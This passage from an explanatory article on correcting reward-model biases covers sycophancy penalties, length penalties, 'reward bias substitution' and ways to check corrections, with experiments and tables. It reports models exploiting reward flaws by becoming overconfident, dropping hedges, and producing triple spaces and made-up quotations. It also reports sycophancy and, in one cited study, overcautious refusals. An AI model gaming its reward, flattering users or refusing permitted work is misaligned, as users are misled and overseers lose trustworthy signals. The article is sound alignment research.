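The penalty requires a detector for agreement, and training may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses, such as supporting a false belief through selective emphasis without stating it. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. That knowledge is close to an answer key, so the penalty is most practical on training prompts written around known misconceptions.

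Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they point to a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues report that the subtraction reduced sycophantic feedback on poems under best-of-N sampling, but that nobody measured whether the selected answers were otherwise good.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

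After the developer subtracts one bias, the reward model's other biases remain, and training may exploit them more than before. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence, and the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. In the normally distributed case that Lamparth and colleagues analyze, training at strength 1 raises each feature by its own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight, so length and confidence both rise by 0.5 standard deviations. If the developer removes the reward for length, training instead lowers length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1, because the length reward had been limiting confidence by favoring longer, more hedged answers. With a correlation of +0.5, the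 same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a public reward model for 600 steps. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each version four times. TriviaQA is a set of open-ended quiz questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is the average probability the model gave that its TriviaQA answers were right.

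| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. With the largest penalty, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and confidence became less useful for predicting which answers were right. The correction would have looked successful to a developer who checked only length and MMLU.

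Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to penalize. In the coin example, the "I think" at the start of answer A would be easy to cut. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the trained model relied more on confidence to earn reward. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so substitution may not explain the whole loss. The results also varied considerably between runs, with a 95% interval of 29 to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy under the largest penalty. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned an answer when challenged, didn't change significantly.

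Other models may respond differently. When Miao and colleagues tested the same kind of length penalty, the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, according to Lamparth and colleagues.

They also tested the calibration method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The same-prompt correlation matters more here because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt.

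A curve fitted across all prompts can cause this discrepancy. Suppose essay prompts get longer answers and higher scores than factual questions, but length doesn't affect scores within either group. The curve would still rise with length, and subtracting it would penalize the longer of two answers to the same essay prompt.

Of the five calibrated reward models, two chose slightly worse AlpacaEval answers than the originals, two chose slightly better ones, and one showed no clear difference. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A rival method from *One Bias After Another* removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. It improved the AlpacaEval choices of four models and worsened those of the fifth. Lamparth and Fein helped develop this method, and the team used the calibration method at a default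 setting without tuning it for each reward model.

### Prompts where length is wanted

Some users want a long answer. Bu and colleagues give the example of "Explain to me like I'm five" and contrast it with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where a short reply is enough. They tested length corrections on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons, which they split by whether raters had chosen the longer answer. They counted a failure when the reward model disagreed with the raters.

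| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Failures where length was preferred | Failures on other pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 62% |
| Training data balanced by length | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 59% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 58% |
| Length weighted by prompt | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | 63% |

The two standard corrections more than doubled failures on pairs where raters had preferred the longer answer, but some of these "failures" may be improvements. A reward model that correctly preferred A in the coin pair, for example, would count as failing because most raters chose the long answer. The table shows how far each correction departs from raters' choices, but not whether the correction undervalues useful detail or rightly ignores padding.

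The last row is Bu and colleagues' own method. It keeps the length output and multiplies it by a weight the model predicts from the prompt, so length can count for more in an explanation than in a factual answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, a language model trained on this reward won 37% of comparisons with one trained on the uncorrected reward and lost 28%. The model trained with ODIN won 28% and lost 31%. The ODIN model did worse on prompts where raters had preferred length and better on the others.

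The weights come from the same ratings as everything else. If raters favor long answers to probability questions because those answers look thorough, the method will learn that such questions need long answers. To distinguish this bias from a real need for detail, the developer needs gold labels on both kinds of prompt, or users who say how much detail they want.

### Checking a correction

A fixed test set can't show whether a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and correction, with identical scores on a fixed set of answers, can lead to success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting language model. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Similarly, in the earlier example, changing the correlation from −0.5 to +0.5 reversed the correction's effect on confidence.

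This result concerns what a test can guarantee, but fixed tests still provide some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with how well the models worked under best-of-N, and at 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A developer can use such tests to reject bad corrections before paying for more training.

The developer should then train two language models from the same starting point, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and have experts or an answer key grade new answers from both. These gold labels should be separate from any used to estimate the bias, because a correction can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Grading about 175 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 56% to 41%, but detecting a fall to 52% would take about 2,400 from each.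 The developer also needs to repeat the training several times with each reward, because the variation between runs can't be measured by grading more answers from one run.

A correction that looks good on old answers may fail on new ones. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues that added a length penalty to DPO. In 11 of 12 settings, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in the trained model's implicit reward on its own answers.

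The comparison should also cover features that the developer didn't correct. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a starting model from a different family. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

A correction can also mislead by changing the overall scale of the scores. If it halves every score difference, the reward model ranks answers exactly as before, but training has the same effect as using the original scores at half the strength. In the coin example, the share of wrong answers at strength 3 would be 39% instead of 62%, although the reward still favors them. Reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction would reveal the change in scale.

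If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only a quarter or half of the estimated bias. If that helps, the full correction was too large. If no fraction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

No list of features will be complete. A separate audit found that the reward model in Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment rewarded triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials, features few developers would think to measure. People may notice a problem that isn't on the list just by talking to the trained model, as some of OpenAI's testers did. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over such concerns even when user trials look good.
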